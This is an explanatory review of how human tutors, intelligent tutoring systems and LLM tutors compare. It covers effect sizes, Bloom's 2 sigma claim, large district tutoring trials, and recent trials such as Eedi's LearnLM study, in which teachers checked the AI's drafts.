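# What human tutors provide that AI tutors may lack, and how to measure it

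## What are human tutoring, tutoring software and LLM tutors, and how are their effects compared?

Tutoring is teaching that a student gets alone or in a small group, in addition to class. For nearly all of its history, only people could do it. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) traces computer tutoring back about half a century. Programs of the late 1960s showed short blocks of material, asked questions and gave immediate feedback on the answers. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built intelligent tutoring systems (ITSs), which guided the student through each step of a solution. The newest kind, the LLM tutor, converses with the student in free text or speech. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it.

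Human tutoring ranges from a volunteer who occasionally helps with homework to a trained tutor who sees the same two students every day. The largest gains come from the intensive end, which researchers call high-impact tutoring. Loeb and Robinson's review of the field, *Tutoring*, describes frequent sessions, a tutor who stays with the student, links to classroom teaching and some way of monitoring progress. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from the National Student Support Accelerator, a Stanford group that has long promoted this kind of tutoring, specifies no more than four students per tutor and at least three sessions and 90 minutes a week for ten weeks or longer.

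### One mistake, four sessions

Ruben, an imaginary ninth-grader, has to solve 9z + 1 = 28. He writes 10z = 28 and gets z = 2.8 instead of 3. *Persistent and Pernicious Errors in Algebraic Problem Solving*, by Booth, Barbieri and colleagues, analyses the assignments of 565 Algebra I students and reproduces one student's work with the same mistake, which it classes as an error about variables. The student has added a plain number to a term with a letter in it, as though both counted the same thing.

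Suppose first that Ruben has a human tutor, who has met him and one classmate three times a week since September. She sees the 10z but doesn't correct it. She asks him what 9z + 1 equals when z is 2 (19), then what 10z equals (20), and waits. Razzaq (2004), in *Tutorial Dialog in an Equation Solving Intelligent Tutoring System*, observed an experienced algebra tutor for an hour and a half, and that tutor also broke problems into simpler steps and asked a new question about each. Ruben crosses out his line. While he starts the next equation, the tutor mentions that he wasn't there on Thursday and asks whether he is over his cold. When he says he's no good at this, she reminds him that he said the same about fractions in October.

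With an ITS, Ruben types 10z = 28 into a window. The program checks the line against its rules for solving the equation and a list of known errors, marks it wrong, and may show a prewritten message about that error. He can click for hints, which become more explicit as he keeps clicking. In the widely used Cognitive Tutor, which Razzaq took as a model for comparison, the last hints tell the student exactly what to do. The program also records each step under a skill and uses that record to select later problems. DataShop's *Cognitive Tutor Data*, the documentation for a set of these logs, includes the skill labels "Combine Like Terms" and "Distribute". An ITS helps during a problem, whereas older programs responded only after the student had finished. However, Ruben usually can't type a question such as "but why can't I add them?" and get an answer.

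He can do that with an LLM tutor. At eleven at night he types that he got 2.8 and the answer key has 3. The program asks for his first line, then generates a reply that nobody wrote beforehand: if each of nine bags holds z marbles and there is one loose marble on the table, is that the same as ten bags? He doesn't see the point of the bags, so it switches to trying z = 2. The conversation can go on for as long as he likes, but it starts only when he opens the laptop and ends when he shuts it. The kind of help he gets also depends on the product. The National Student Support Accelerator distinguishes tools built around learning goals from general-purpose chatbots, which often just supply answers. A general-purpose chatbot might have solved the equation for him.

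In hybrid tutoring, a person supports students while they use tutoring software. Ruben works with the same LLM tutor during a school period, and an adult looking after fifteen students sees on her screen that he has been stuck on one problem for eight minutes. She comes over, asks what's going on, gets him to put his question to the program, and promises to look at his progress on Thursday. She may not explain any algebra. Researchers use "hybrid" loosely, and the National Student Support Accelerator's *Five Years of Tutoring Research* also applies it to the reverse arrangement, in which a human tutor leads the session and AI gives the tutor suggestions. From the student's side, that is still human tutoring.

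### Teaching the subject and dealing with the student

Finding out what Ruben had misunderstood, picking z = 2 as a test case and setting the next equation helped teach him algebra. These are instructional functions, and all four arrangements perform some version of them. The tutor also noticed the missed Thursday, remembered October and expected him back. These are relational functions because they work through the relationship, and software on its own either omits or imitates them.

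Instruction and relationship building sometimes overlap, since a patient question about a wrong step can both diagnose the error and show the student that somebody is interested in his thinking. Observers can still count the two separately. Loeb and Robinson cite a study of early reading in which students alone with a tutor received more than twice as much individual instructional attention and relationship building as students in pairs. Since both rise when the group shrinks, a trial that varies only group size can't show which of them raised the scores.

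The brief from the National Student Support Accelerator orders tutoring models by what it calls relational intensity, the depth and consistency of the human connection between student and tutor. At the high end, a live tutor runs the session, in person or online, with or without AI in the background. In the middle, an AI does the tutoring while an adult monitors and helps when needed. At the low end, the student works with the AI alone. An intelligent tutoring system (ITS) that a student uses alone at home would also sit at the low end, next to a far more fluent LLM tutor used the same way, because the scale ignores what the software can do.

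The spectrum is a rough ordering with no units. It ranks in-person and remote tutors together, although the group's research summary reports that tutors form weaker connections with students online and that those students miss more sessions. The brief also colours each model by the strength of its evidence, from green for human-led tutoring to red for AI alone, so readers can easily mistake "little evidence" for "doesn't work". The brief describes AI-only tutoring as having "unknown effectiveness". SCALE's *Homework Helper or AI Tutor?*, a commentary from the Stanford initiative behind the brief, adds that the spectrum does not assume that more human contact always makes a tool better, or that every student needs the same amount.

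### Reading an effect size

Trials use different tests, so researchers put their results on a common scale, the effect size in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. The effect size is

(average score of the tutored group − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

*Reporting*, training material from the What Works Clearinghouse, the US government body that reviews education studies, includes an example from a study of Reading Recovery, a tutoring programme for first-graders. Children in the programme averaged 6.64 on a test of their awareness of sounds in words, and the comparison children averaged 5.58. Dividing the gap of 1.06 by the standard deviation, which was about 2.5 points in both groups, gives an effect size of roughly 0.4 SD. The study had only 74 children and the difference was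 not statistically significant, so it could still be due to chance. Effect sizes should therefore be reported with their sample sizes.

An effect size is easier to picture as a change in percentile. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of 0.30 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The same gain moves a student near the bottom up fewer percentiles, because fewer students score in that range. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, calculates that the 0.23 SD effect from a trial of intensive maths tutoring in Chicago high schools would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 59th, or from the 10th to the 15th.

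An effect of 0.30 SD is closer to small than to large by the convention that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in the 1960s, in which 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Kraft objects that Cohen based these thresholds on a handful of tightly controlled laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates. Across 747 randomised trials of education programmes, the median effect was 0.10 SD, and Kraft proposes calling anything from 0.20 upwards large. By that standard, a tutor who raises scores by 0.30 SD has a large effect.

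Effects expressed in standard deviations (SD) are less comparable than they look, however. They are often two to four times larger on tests that researchers design around their own lesson than on broad state tests. They also depend on which standard deviation is used. The same gain in the Chicago study is 0.23 SD against the spread of scores in the control group and 0.19 SD against the national spread. Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* that reading one additional word per minute corresponded to between 0.03 and 0.55 SD across studies of reading programmes in poorer countries. So an AI tutor's large effect on a short quiz about the day's topic does not show that it works better than a year of human tutoring with a smaller effect on a state exam.

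### Offered, used, and used enough

In a randomised trial, researchers offer tutoring to students chosen at random. The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference in outcomes between all students who were offered tutoring, including those who never turned up or logged on, and all those who weren't. It differs from the effect of receiving tutoring. Kraft notes that in the Chicago trial, offering tutoring raised maths scores by 0.13 SD and receiving it raised them by 0.23 SD.

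Suppose a school offers an AI tutor to 100 students and 40 use it. Those 40 gain 0.25 SD each and the other 60 gain nothing. The average gain over all 100 is 0.10 SD, which is the intention-to-treat effect. Dividing this by the take-up, the share of students who use the tutor at all (here 0.40), gives the 0.25 SD gain among users. The division is valid only if the offer has no effect on students who don't use the tutor and the comparison students have no access to it. Comparing the 40 users directly with everyone else would be a mistake, because the users chose to log on and were probably keener to begin with. We also can't tell from the 0.25 SD what the other 60 would gain if somebody got them to start.

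A district deciding whether to buy the software for every student needs the effect on everyone assigned, 0.10. A designer judging the quality of the explanations cares more about the effect on students who used the software, 0.25. Loeb and Robinson note that in many early trials of human tutoring nearly every assigned student took part, so the two effects were almost equal. Take-up is often much lower in AI tutoring and opt-in tutoring, so the two can differ widely. Using a different effect for each kind of tutor then biases the comparison. For example, comparing an AI tutor's effect on its users with human tutoring's effect on everyone assigned favors the AI tutor.

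Take-up counts a student who logged on once the same as one who came every day. Dosage, the tutoring time a student receives compared with the time planned, distinguishes the two. The National Student Support Accelerator cites a study of 181,000 students with access to a supplementary maths platform, in which 59% logged on at least once but only 5% reached the recommended 30 minutes a week. In high-impact tutoring, students receive much of their dosage because sessions are timetabled and a tutor is waiting in the room.

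### Compared with what?

An effect size compares two groups, but headlines tend to mention only one. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* describes the choices open to a student who is stuck on physics homework: a button that calls up a human tutor who can see the screen, a program that helps with each step, a textbook or video, or problems with at most feedback on the final answer. A trial could compare an AI tutor with any of these, or with no help, and each comparison would measure something different.

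| What the comparison students get | Question that the trial answers |
|---|---|
| A human tutor | Could the software stand in for the person? |
| An ordinary class | Does it beat what the school already does? |
| A textbook or video | Does the interaction add anything to the material? |
| Other software | Does this product, or this one feature, improve on the last? |
| Nothing | Is studying with it better than not studying the topic? |

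The measured effect of an ITS can depend heavily on what it is compared with. In a review of ITSs in colleges that Kulik and Fletcher summarise, students who used an ITS scored 0.86 SD above students who received no instruction, 0.37 SD above students in conventional teaching, and 0.25 SD below students with human tutors. The 0.86 figure is the least informative because it includes the gains that any lesson on the topic would have produced.

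Comparing a program with a near-copy of itself is useful for the narrower purpose of isolating one feature's effect. Razzaq built two versions of an equation tutor, one with the usual hints and one that also broke problems down and asked the student new questions, as the human tutor had done. Students using the dialogue version did 0.4 SD better. Because the versions otherwise matched, this difference would suggest that the dialogue helped, but the study had only 15 students and the result was not statistically significant.

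A direct comparison of human and AI tutors can miss a tutor's effect on attendance, depending on how researchers run it. If they seat every student with one tutor or the other for an hour, they ensure attendance themselves, and the comparison mostly measures instruction. Suppose an LLM tutor matches a human tutor under those conditions, and a student named Ruben understands 9z + 1 equally well with either. The following Thursday, he is tired and behind, and he stays away. A human tutor would notice his absence and go to look for him, while the program would stay closed on his laptop.

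## How much do students gain from human tutors, and did earlier tutoring software match them?

Claims for tutoring usually start from *The 2 Sigma Problem* (Bloom, 1984), which reported that the average student with a tutor finished two standard deviations above the average student in an ordinary class, ahead of 98% of that class. Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, thought a tutor for every child would cost too much, so the "problem" in his title was to find a way of teaching whole classes that worked as well as tutoring. Software developers took up the problem, and Sal Khan of Khan Academy called his 2023 talk promoting an AI tutor "The Two Sigma Solution".

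### Three weeks of probability and map-making

Bloom took the figure from two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, who randomly assigned fourth, fifth and eighth graders to three kinds of teaching. Some sat in an ordinary class of about 30. Others sat in a class of the same size that used mastery learning, in which students took a short test after each unit, got help with whatever they had missed, and took a parallel test. The rest had a tutor. All the students had eleven lessons over three weeks on probability or cartography, which were new to them. On the final test, the mastery-learning students scored about one standard deviation above the ordinary class, and the tutored students about two.

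The tutored students also took the mastery tests, so the experiments did not measure tutoring alone. Paul von Hippel reviewed the dissertations in *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024) and found that the experiments were small but well designed and combined tutoring with several other changes. Tutored students who fell short on a quiz got feedback and a second quiz, which the ordinary classes did not. In the third week of Anania's experiment, tutored students scored 30 percentage points higher on the second quiz than on the first, although Bloom had written that they needed very little of this corrective work. Burke reported that the extra work also gave them about an hour more teaching a week. Their tutors, unlike the class teachers, had practised giving hints and feedback. The sessions also replaced the class, whereas most tutoring is given in addition to it.

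Mastery learning without a tutor produced a gain of about 1.1 SD, so von Hippel attributes roughly half of the famous 2 SD effect to testing and feedback. That leaves 0.9 SD for the tutor, which is close to what other studies find on similar tests. He cites a 1982 review of 65 tutoring studies by Cohen, Kulik and Kulik, in which the average effect was 0.84 SD on tests the researchers wrote and 0.27 SD on broader standardised tests. Only one of the 65 studies found an effect as large as 2 SD, and it included 32 tutored students.

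Kurt VanLehn, who studies tutoring software at Arizona State University, examined the same experiments in a 2011 review, *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*. He notes (in a passage quoted on the blog Isegoria) that the tutors were undergraduates with a week of training, and that in five of the six experiments each tutor had three students at a time. He adds that tutored students had to score 90% before moving on, while students in the mastery classes needed 80%, and he thinks this could explain the whole gap between the two groups. Von Hippel reports different pass marks, 80% in Anania's study and 90% in Burke's, so this explanation is less certain than the one about extra quizzes.

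Anania and Burke's result is probably real for what they tested, but it's a poor benchmark for a year of maths tutoring or for an AI tutor, because hardly anyone offers the same package and then tests students only on three weeks of a topic that was new to them.

### What school trials find

Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan pooled 96 randomised trials in *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (2020) and found an average effect of 0.37 SD. The 2024 journal version lowered the average to 0.29 SD. They defined tutoring as one-to-one or small-group teaching by teachers, volunteers, parents or paraprofessionals (paid tutors without a teaching certificate). Teachers and paraprofessionals produced larger gains than volunteers and parents, and tutoring during school hours worked better than tutoring after school.

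Nickow and colleagues suspect that some programmes showed weaker effects because the tutoring often didn't happen. It is hard to ensure that a parent tutors a child four evenings a week, or that a teenager stays after school. Most trials report intention-to-treat effects, so missed sessions lower the average. The measured effects of human tutoring therefore already reflect attendance.

The most informative trials for older students are those of Saga Education, which runs maths tutoring in high schools. *Not Too Late* (Guryan, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) reports trials that randomised about 5,300 disadvantaged students in Chicago over two successive years. Tutored students had a 50-minute session every school day, two students to a tutor, as a timetabled course for credit. Half of each session covered earlier material the student hadn't mastered, and the other half followed the current maths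 class. The tutors were mostly recent graduates with strong maths skills, who received about 100 hours of summer training and a salary of $17,000. The programme cost $3,200 to $4,800 per student per year, up to about a quarter of what the city's schools spent on each pupil.

Students who took part gained 0.18 SD on standardised maths tests in the first trial and 0.40 SD in the second. Some of this difference may be because tutoring mostly replaced a second daily algebra lesson in the first trial, so many comparison students also got extra maths, while in the second it replaced an elective such as art. Pooling both trials, Guryan and colleagues still found a gain of 0.23 SD in eleventh grade, a year or two after the tutoring. They estimated a 1.3 percentage point increase in on-time graduation, but this was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

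In the first trial, the effect of being offered tutoring was 0.09 SD, half the effect of receiving it, which implies that about half of the assigned students took part. Participation was this low partly because the researchers drew up their lists in the summer, and a fifth of the students on them were not enrolled at any study school when the year began.

Because Saga students spent fifty minutes a day with the same adult, the researchers tested whether the tutoring also worked as mentoring. In surveys, tutored students did not report more or stronger relationships with adults than comparison students did. The researchers also detected no effect on grit, conscientiousness or students' sense of control over their lives. They found some suggestive evidence that tutoring worked because it is easier to teach two students at their own level than thirty. These results are good evidence against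 the idea that Saga worked by changing students' character. They tell us less about whether a tutor can persuade a reluctant student to attend, because Saga sessions were on the school timetable and earned credit.

### Why the effect shrinks in large programmes

After the pandemic, American districts spent billions of dollars on tutoring, partly because of reported average effects between 0.3 and 0.4 SD. In *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale*, Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) asked whether those averages apply to a district-wide programme. They collected 265 randomised trials of human tutoring in groups of up to eight that measured reading or maths test scores, and they preferred estimates of the effect of offering tutoring. The average effect was 0.42 SD, but most of the trials were very small. The average was 0.55 SD in programmes with fewer than 100 students, 0.32 in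 those with 100 to 399, 0.25 in those with 400 to 999, and 0.14 in those with 1,000 or more.

They then kept only the American programmes, and only tests that the research team had not designed. From these they expect a gain of 0.21 SD from a programme for 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD from a larger one, between a third and a half of the full average. The second figure is uncertain because only nine trials in the whole collection covered programmes of that size. Studies without randomisation, which include many more students, find even smaller gains. England's National Tutoring Programme raised maths scores by 0.06 SD and English scores by 0.03 SD in the upper years of primary school, and had no measurable effect on 14- to 16-year-olds. Auditors in the Australian state of Victoria found no significant effect of the state's tutoring scheme.

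Some of the decline may be an artefact of how researchers publish and measure results. Trials in peer-reviewed journals had an average effect of 0.45 SD, compared with 0.22 SD in other reports. That gap would fit a tendency not to publish disappointing results, although the two more formal checks that Kraft and colleagues ran found little sign of it. Small programmes also tend to pick similar students, whose scores vary less, so the same gain produces a larger effect size.

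Small programmes also serve different students, who were 13 percentage points more likely to be learning English, 11 points more likely to receive special education and 8 points more likely to come from low-income homes than students in larger programmes. If students like these gain most from a tutor, as some earlier trials suggest, a programme that expands beyond them will have a smaller average effect even if the quality of tutoring stays the same.

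Larger programmes also tended to offer less intensive tutoring. Those serving more than 400 students were about ten percentage points less likely to tutor one-to-one than the smallest ones. Planned tutoring time was 39 hours in programmes of 100 to 399 students and 27 hours in those with 1,000 or more. When Kraft and colleagues adjusted for programme and study features, the link between programme size and effect weakened by roughly 30%. On that basis, the National Student Support Accelerator attributes a third of the drop in effect to lower dosage and bigger groups. That share is probably too high, because the adjustment also covered test type, country, subject and decade.

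Evidence on the separate effects of group size and dosage is mixed. Average effects were 0.43 SD for one student per tutor, 0.41 for two, 0.30 for three and 0.34 for four. Ten experiments have compared group sizes directly, and they mostly favour the smaller group, but seldom by enough to rule out chance. Programmes that planned more than 60 hours had the smallest raw average effects, possibly because schools give the longest programmes to the students who are struggling most. The four experiments that randomly assigned different amounts of tutoring more often favoured the larger amount. Stanford SCALE's *You've Paid for Tutoring. Here's How to Make Sure It Works* describes a study of several districts that also favours more tutoring. The largest effect, about three and a half months of learning, was in a New Mexico district where students got more than 2,000 minutes a year, although a district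 that manages this may well be better run in other ways too.

These are all planned hours. Trials rarely report how many hours students received, so a programme in which half the students skip half the sessions looks the same in the data as one with perfect attendance. According to Education Week (2025), schools often find it hard to reproduce the conditions behind the best results, which include about 50 hours of tutoring over a semester. *The Dosage Dilemma* (2026), a study of in-school programmes, notes in its abstract that participation rarely reaches the level schools want. Low attendance does not explain every weak result, however. Nashville staffed its programme largely with its own teachers, and students attended often, yet reading scores rose by only 0.09 SD and maths scores did not rise at all.

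Larger tutoring programmes had smaller effects, but the drop was smaller among those that followed the recommended design. Kraft and colleagues defined this design as tutoring in person, during school hours, at least three times a week for at least 15 hours, with no more than three students per tutor and a set curriculum. The effect fell by 18% between programmes of under 100 students and those of 100 to 399 with this design, compared with 42% across all trials. For programmes of 400 to 999 students, the drops were 44% and 54%, so the design's advantage was much smaller. Keeping the same tutor all year is also usually recommended, but too few trials reported whether they did so to test it in this way.

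### Software that checks every step

VanLehn's 2011 review is the main source for the claim that software had caught up with human tutors before LLMs existed. He sorted programs by how much work a student does before the program responds. With an answer-based program, a student solves the problem on paper, types in the result and finds out whether it's right. If Ruben enters 2.8, he learns that it's wrong and has to find the faulty line himself. A step-based program marks the line 10z = 28 as soon as he enters it. A substep-based program asks him for the reasoning behind the line, as a human tutor might. Most ITSs are step-based or substep-based.

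Researchers widely believed that shorter intervals meant more learning. They expected gains of about 0.3 SD from answer-based programs, 1.0 from ITSs and 2.0 from human tutors, the last figure being Bloom's. VanLehn compared each of them with "no tutoring", by which he meant teaching the same content without a tutor. He found effects of 0.76 SD for ITSs and 0.79 SD for adult human tutors. The effect for answer-based programs was 0.31 SD, according to *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a University of Pennsylvania course page that reports on the same review. Gains therefore rose when software responded to steps instead of answers, but hardly rose further with human tutors, a pattern called the interaction plateau. A likely reason is that students who know which line is wrong can often fix it alone, so a tutor who talks them through the reasoning within that line adds little.

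The result lowered expectations of human tutors more than it raised expectations of software. The effect size for ITSs was below the 1.0 that researchers had assumed, and the effect size for human tutors was well under half of Bloom's. VanLehn (2011) nevertheless gave a talk that year on how to improve ITSs further, now that they were "as effective as human tutors", and later argued in a book chapter that human tutors and some tutoring systems behave alike and are about equally effective.

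Two later meta-analyses found that students learned more with tutoring software than with conventional teaching. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* (Ma, Adesope and colleagues, 2014) pooled 107 effect sizes from about 14,000 students. Students using the software scored 0.42 SD higher than students in teacher-led classes and 0.35 SD higher than students working from textbooks. They scored 0.11 SD lower than students with individual human tutors, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Kulik and Fletcher found a median gain of 0.66 SD over conventional teaching in 50 evaluations, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 75th percentile.

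### Is 0.76 as good as 0.79?

Taken at face value, these figures mean that software had matched human tutors by 2011. That is fairly well supported for explaining, hinting and correcting within a lesson. One of the studies in LearnLab's *Plateau study* compared expert human tutors, a program that held a dialogue with the student, a step-based program and a text to read. Only the students who read the text learned significantly less. The human tutors did not come out ahead of the programs, even though any encouragement they gave during those sessions would have counted in their favour.

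The two averages come mostly from separate experiments, however, each with its own comparison group. LearnLab knew of no study that had compared human tutors, an ITS and simpler software side by side. When researchers compared human tutors with an ITS directly, the human tutors tended to do slightly better. Their advantage was 0.11 SD in the analysis by Ma and colleagues and 0.25 SD in the review of college courses that Kulik and Fletcher summarise. In a study of physics homework, human tutors had an effect of 1.31 SD and step-based software 1.01 SD. LearnLab counts this as support for the plateau, since both effects are large, but the gap of 0.30 SD is bigger than the effect that Kraft and colleagues expect from a large tutoring programme.

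Kulik and Fletcher found that the measured gain from an intelligent tutoring system depended heavily on whether the test was local, meaning written to fit the course, or standardised. Cohen, Kulik and Kulik had found the same for human tutors decades earlier.

| Average effect, in SD | Tests written for the lesson | Standardised tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutoring (Cohen, Kulik and Kulik) | 0.84 | 0.27 |
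| ITSs (Kulik and Fletcher) | 0.73 | 0.13 |

Human tutors and tutoring software produce about the same gains on tests close to the lesson. On broad tests, both effects are much smaller, and the human effect is about twice as large. This comparison is rough because the human studies are much older, and because intelligent tutoring systems usually replace part of a class in evaluations, whereas many human tutors add hours. VanLehn's effect size of 0.76 for software and the 0.16 that a large human tutoring programme achieves on a state test don't show that software is better, because the gap mainly reflects the different kinds of test.

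VanLehn's review also defined human tutoring more narrowly than schools do. He counted only one adult working with one student, which excluded five of the six experiments behind Bloom's claim. Saga's pairs would not have qualified, nor would most of the tutoring that districts bought after the pandemic. The review therefore compared software with human tutors in an arrangement that should suit the tutors, which counts in the software's favour. But the restriction leaves out much of what tutors must do in a school programme, such as keeping a group from September to June.

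Most of these experiments also appear to have been short and supervised. LearnLab describes laboratory sessions in which students read a short text and worked through a few problems. In two of the experiments that VanLehn reviewed, students who only read a text learned as much as those with a tutor. He wondered whether the tutored students had got tired, since they also had to write essays and answer a tutor's questions. That concern is about fatigue in a single session, not about whether students keep using a tutor months into the school year. Some of the evidence did come from real courses, and Anania's students had their tutors for three weeks, but even there students used the tutor because the school timetable or their homework required it.

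Under those conditions a tutor cannot raise attendance, because the experimenter or the school has already arranged it, and a student's wish to come back next week cannot affect a test given the same day. VanLehn's figures are a reasonable answer to whether students learn as much from software once they are working with it, but they don't show what happens when students can stay away. Human tutoring has a considerably smaller effect across whole districts than in small trials, even with a paid adult waiting in the room. Software that students use on their own may lose more of its effect, because too few students usually use it enough to learn much, as the National Student Support Accelerator notes.

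## Do students learn as much from an LLM tutor as from a person?

Very few trials have directly compared LLM tutors with human tutors. Three recent ones did, all in maths. Students did about as well with the AI in one trial, and worse in at least some respects in the other two. There was reason to expect LLM tutors to do at least as well as people, because VanLehn found that older software taught about as well as human tutors within a session, and LLM tutors can also answer students' own questions.

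### A model that drafts and a teacher who checks

Eedi, a British company, runs a maths platform that hundreds of UK secondary schools use in lessons. In its multiple-choice questions, each wrong option corresponds to a particular misconception. A student who picks one gets either a prewritten hint about that misconception or a typed chat with a human tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) tested whether an LLM could write the tutor's side of that chat. The LLM was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training in teaching. It was prompted to ask short questions that would lead the student to find the mistake, without giving away the answer.

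The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 who used Eedi in class for an hour a week. The researchers randomly assigned 91 of them to hints and 74 to tutoring. Whenever a tutored student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform alerted a team of 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, and randomly chose one of two kinds of help. Either a tutor chatted with the student directly, or LearnLM drafted each message and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it. The platform chose again for every session, so the same group of students got both kinds of help, and a difference between the two is unlikely to come from one group being better at maths.

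After the help, the student tried the same question again. A student who still got it wrong had two attempts at a new question on the topic. The researchers also recorded whether each student got the first question of the next unit right, before any further help. That question covered a new topic that built on the last one.

| Answered correctly | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, with a tutor checking | By guessing |
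|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Any question on the topic after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25% |

On the topic they were tutored on, students did equally well with an LLM tutor and a human tutor, and far better with either than with a hint. This is a fairly easy test, since the tutored students had just spent several minutes discussing the same question.

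Results on the next topic are more interesting because students had to answer on their own. Their success rate was 5.5 percentage points higher after sessions with LearnLM than after sessions with human tutors. The 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, are 61.1% to 71.2% for LearnLM and 55.8% to 65.4% for human tutors, so they overlap considerably. The interval for the difference runs from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 points in LearnLM's. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. This looks more like a promising result from one short trial than the clear advantage they describe.

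LearnLM matched or beat human tutors on an outcome that the human tutors barely improved. Students with a human tutor did only 4.5 points better on the next topic than students who had read a hint, and those two intervals overlap as well.

If LearnLM's lead is real, its style of questioning may explain it. All five tutors interviewed mentioned that LearnLM tended to ask students to explain. One said that before the trial she had mainly tried to work out the misconception herself, whereas LearnLM's drafts asked students why they chose their answer. Three said they had learned from the drafts. If they then used the same questions in their own sessions, the trial would understate the difference between LearnLM and human tutors.

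### What the tutors changed

Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unaltered, and another 2% after changing a character or two, usually to remove an emoji. When they later reviewed the messages they had changed, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. So LearnLM rarely got the maths wrong, but the platform had given it the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. LearnLM therefore did not have to diagnose the error, which is one of a tutor's harder jobs.

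Most of the 926 edits concerned the student. The largest group, 44.3%, adjusted the conversation's pace, because LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after the student had run out of patience. One tutor described a child who has found the answer, is then asked why it is right, and wants to know whether they can go. Another said students often "got frustrated, and then they lost complete interest in the question". A further 19.5% changed the tone or persona. Tutors made messages more personal and cut emojis that one tutor thought came across as "a bit fake". One tutor liked to greet a student she had helped before with "Oh Sarah, it's you again". LearnLM couldn't do this because its prompt contained nothing about earlier sessions.

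About 590 edits, or roughly one draft in six, were for pacing or tone. These edits served relational functions, so a person supplied those functions in both conditions. They reached a larger share of students than that, because a session contains several messages. If tutors had spread their edits evenly, a session with five drafts would have had a 77% chance of including at least one edit of any kind. Edits probably clustered in difficult sessions, which would lower that figure, but an unsupervised model would also have been most likely to lose the student in those sessions.

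The trial therefore compared a tutor working alone with a tutor who had a good drafting assistant. The second arrangement was unlikely to do much worse, since the tutor could always replace the draft. The trial doesn't show how students would have done with LearnLM alone.

Students couldn't tell which kind of session they were in. The chat window looked the same in both, and when they agreed to take part, the researchers had told them that tutors might use AI support. In both conditions a person read what they typed, and they had good reason to think so. That could matter if students respond differently to the same help depending on who they think is giving it, which *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) examines.

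The arrangement also limited the human tutors, who worked remotely by typed chat and joined only after a student had made a mistake. A Saga tutor sees the same students every day and has far more chance to build a relationship with them. The trial also provides little evidence about motivation, because only 27 students answered the final survey and it compared tutoring of either kind (rated 3.9 out of 5 for helpfulness) with hints (3.6).

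Eedi correctly says in a newsletter that its trial is "not definitive proof", although its chief executive, Ben Caulfield, said in the company's press release that the research was the "first definitive proof" that AI can safely deliver tutoring of the same quality at scale. The broadcaster KRDO reports a more modest proposal from Eedi's Groot, who suggests using AI as a "front line" tutor and bringing in a person when a student derails the conversation or has a misconception that the AI can't correct. That would reverse the arrangement that Stanford researchers tested in 2024, in which human tutors led the conversation and an AI suggested what to say.

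### An AI tutor with nobody checking

In a Cambridge experiment, Ennion and McLellan (2026) tested AI tutoring without a supervisor. *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search* describes how they gave hard maths questions to students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college to study how students respond to difficulty, including how much effort they put in and whether they then look for more of a challenge.

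*How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned about 150 students to get help from a human teacher, the open internet, or Tutor Me, a simplified version of Khan Academy's LLM tutor, Khanmigo. The eight questions, split into two sections, were all above the students' current level and got gradually harder. Students decided how many to attempt and how much help to ask for. Afterwards they chose from a set of hypothetical future questions, and the difficulty of their choices was the measure of challenge-seeking.

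Xinhua (2026) adds, from the university's announcement, that each section lasted 20 minutes, the teacher and the AI both gave hints instead of answers, and the search engine had its AI features switched off. Students with the teacher solved the most problems. They also reported the largest drop in difficulty between the sections, although the questions got harder. Students with the AI tutor reported significantly more effort in the second section than students with the teacher. The three groups did not differ significantly in the difficulty of the questions they chose at the end, which depended mostly on how much they already liked a challenge.

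The effort result could mean that the AI kept students working when they might have given up, which is how Ennion interprets it. But students also work harder when they get less useful help, and the students who reported more effort were not the ones who solved the most problems. Students' own effort ratings can't separate these two explanations on their own.

Students' stress followed the same pattern as the number of problems solved. At the end, 19.2% of students with the AI tutor said they felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of those with the teacher and 32% of those with only a search engine. The three groups returned 154 usable questionnaires in total, so these shares represent about 10, 3 and 16 students. The AI tutor seems to have been less stressful than a search engine alone, but the gap between the AI and the teacher is only about seven students.

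Ennion's explanation is that teachers are better at detecting confusion and frustration and changing their approach in response. The experiment didn't isolate this, and other explanations would also fit, such as the teacher giving clearer hints. But Ennion's explanation is consistent with the Eedi trial, where tutors most often overrode LearnLM because a student was getting frustrated. The paper's abstract describes the AI tutor as a "qualitatively different kind of learning 'other'" that may keep students engaged without providing all the support a person can. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, suggests in his commentary on the paper that human tutors may motivate and challenge students better, or that the machine may offer a different kind of support.

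The study took place at a single college, and the research grant that Ennion describes paid for one human teacher. If that teacher was unusually good, the comparison would overstate how well human tutors do in general. The students also had help available while they solved the problems, so the results show how well they performed with each kind of support, not how much they learned from it.

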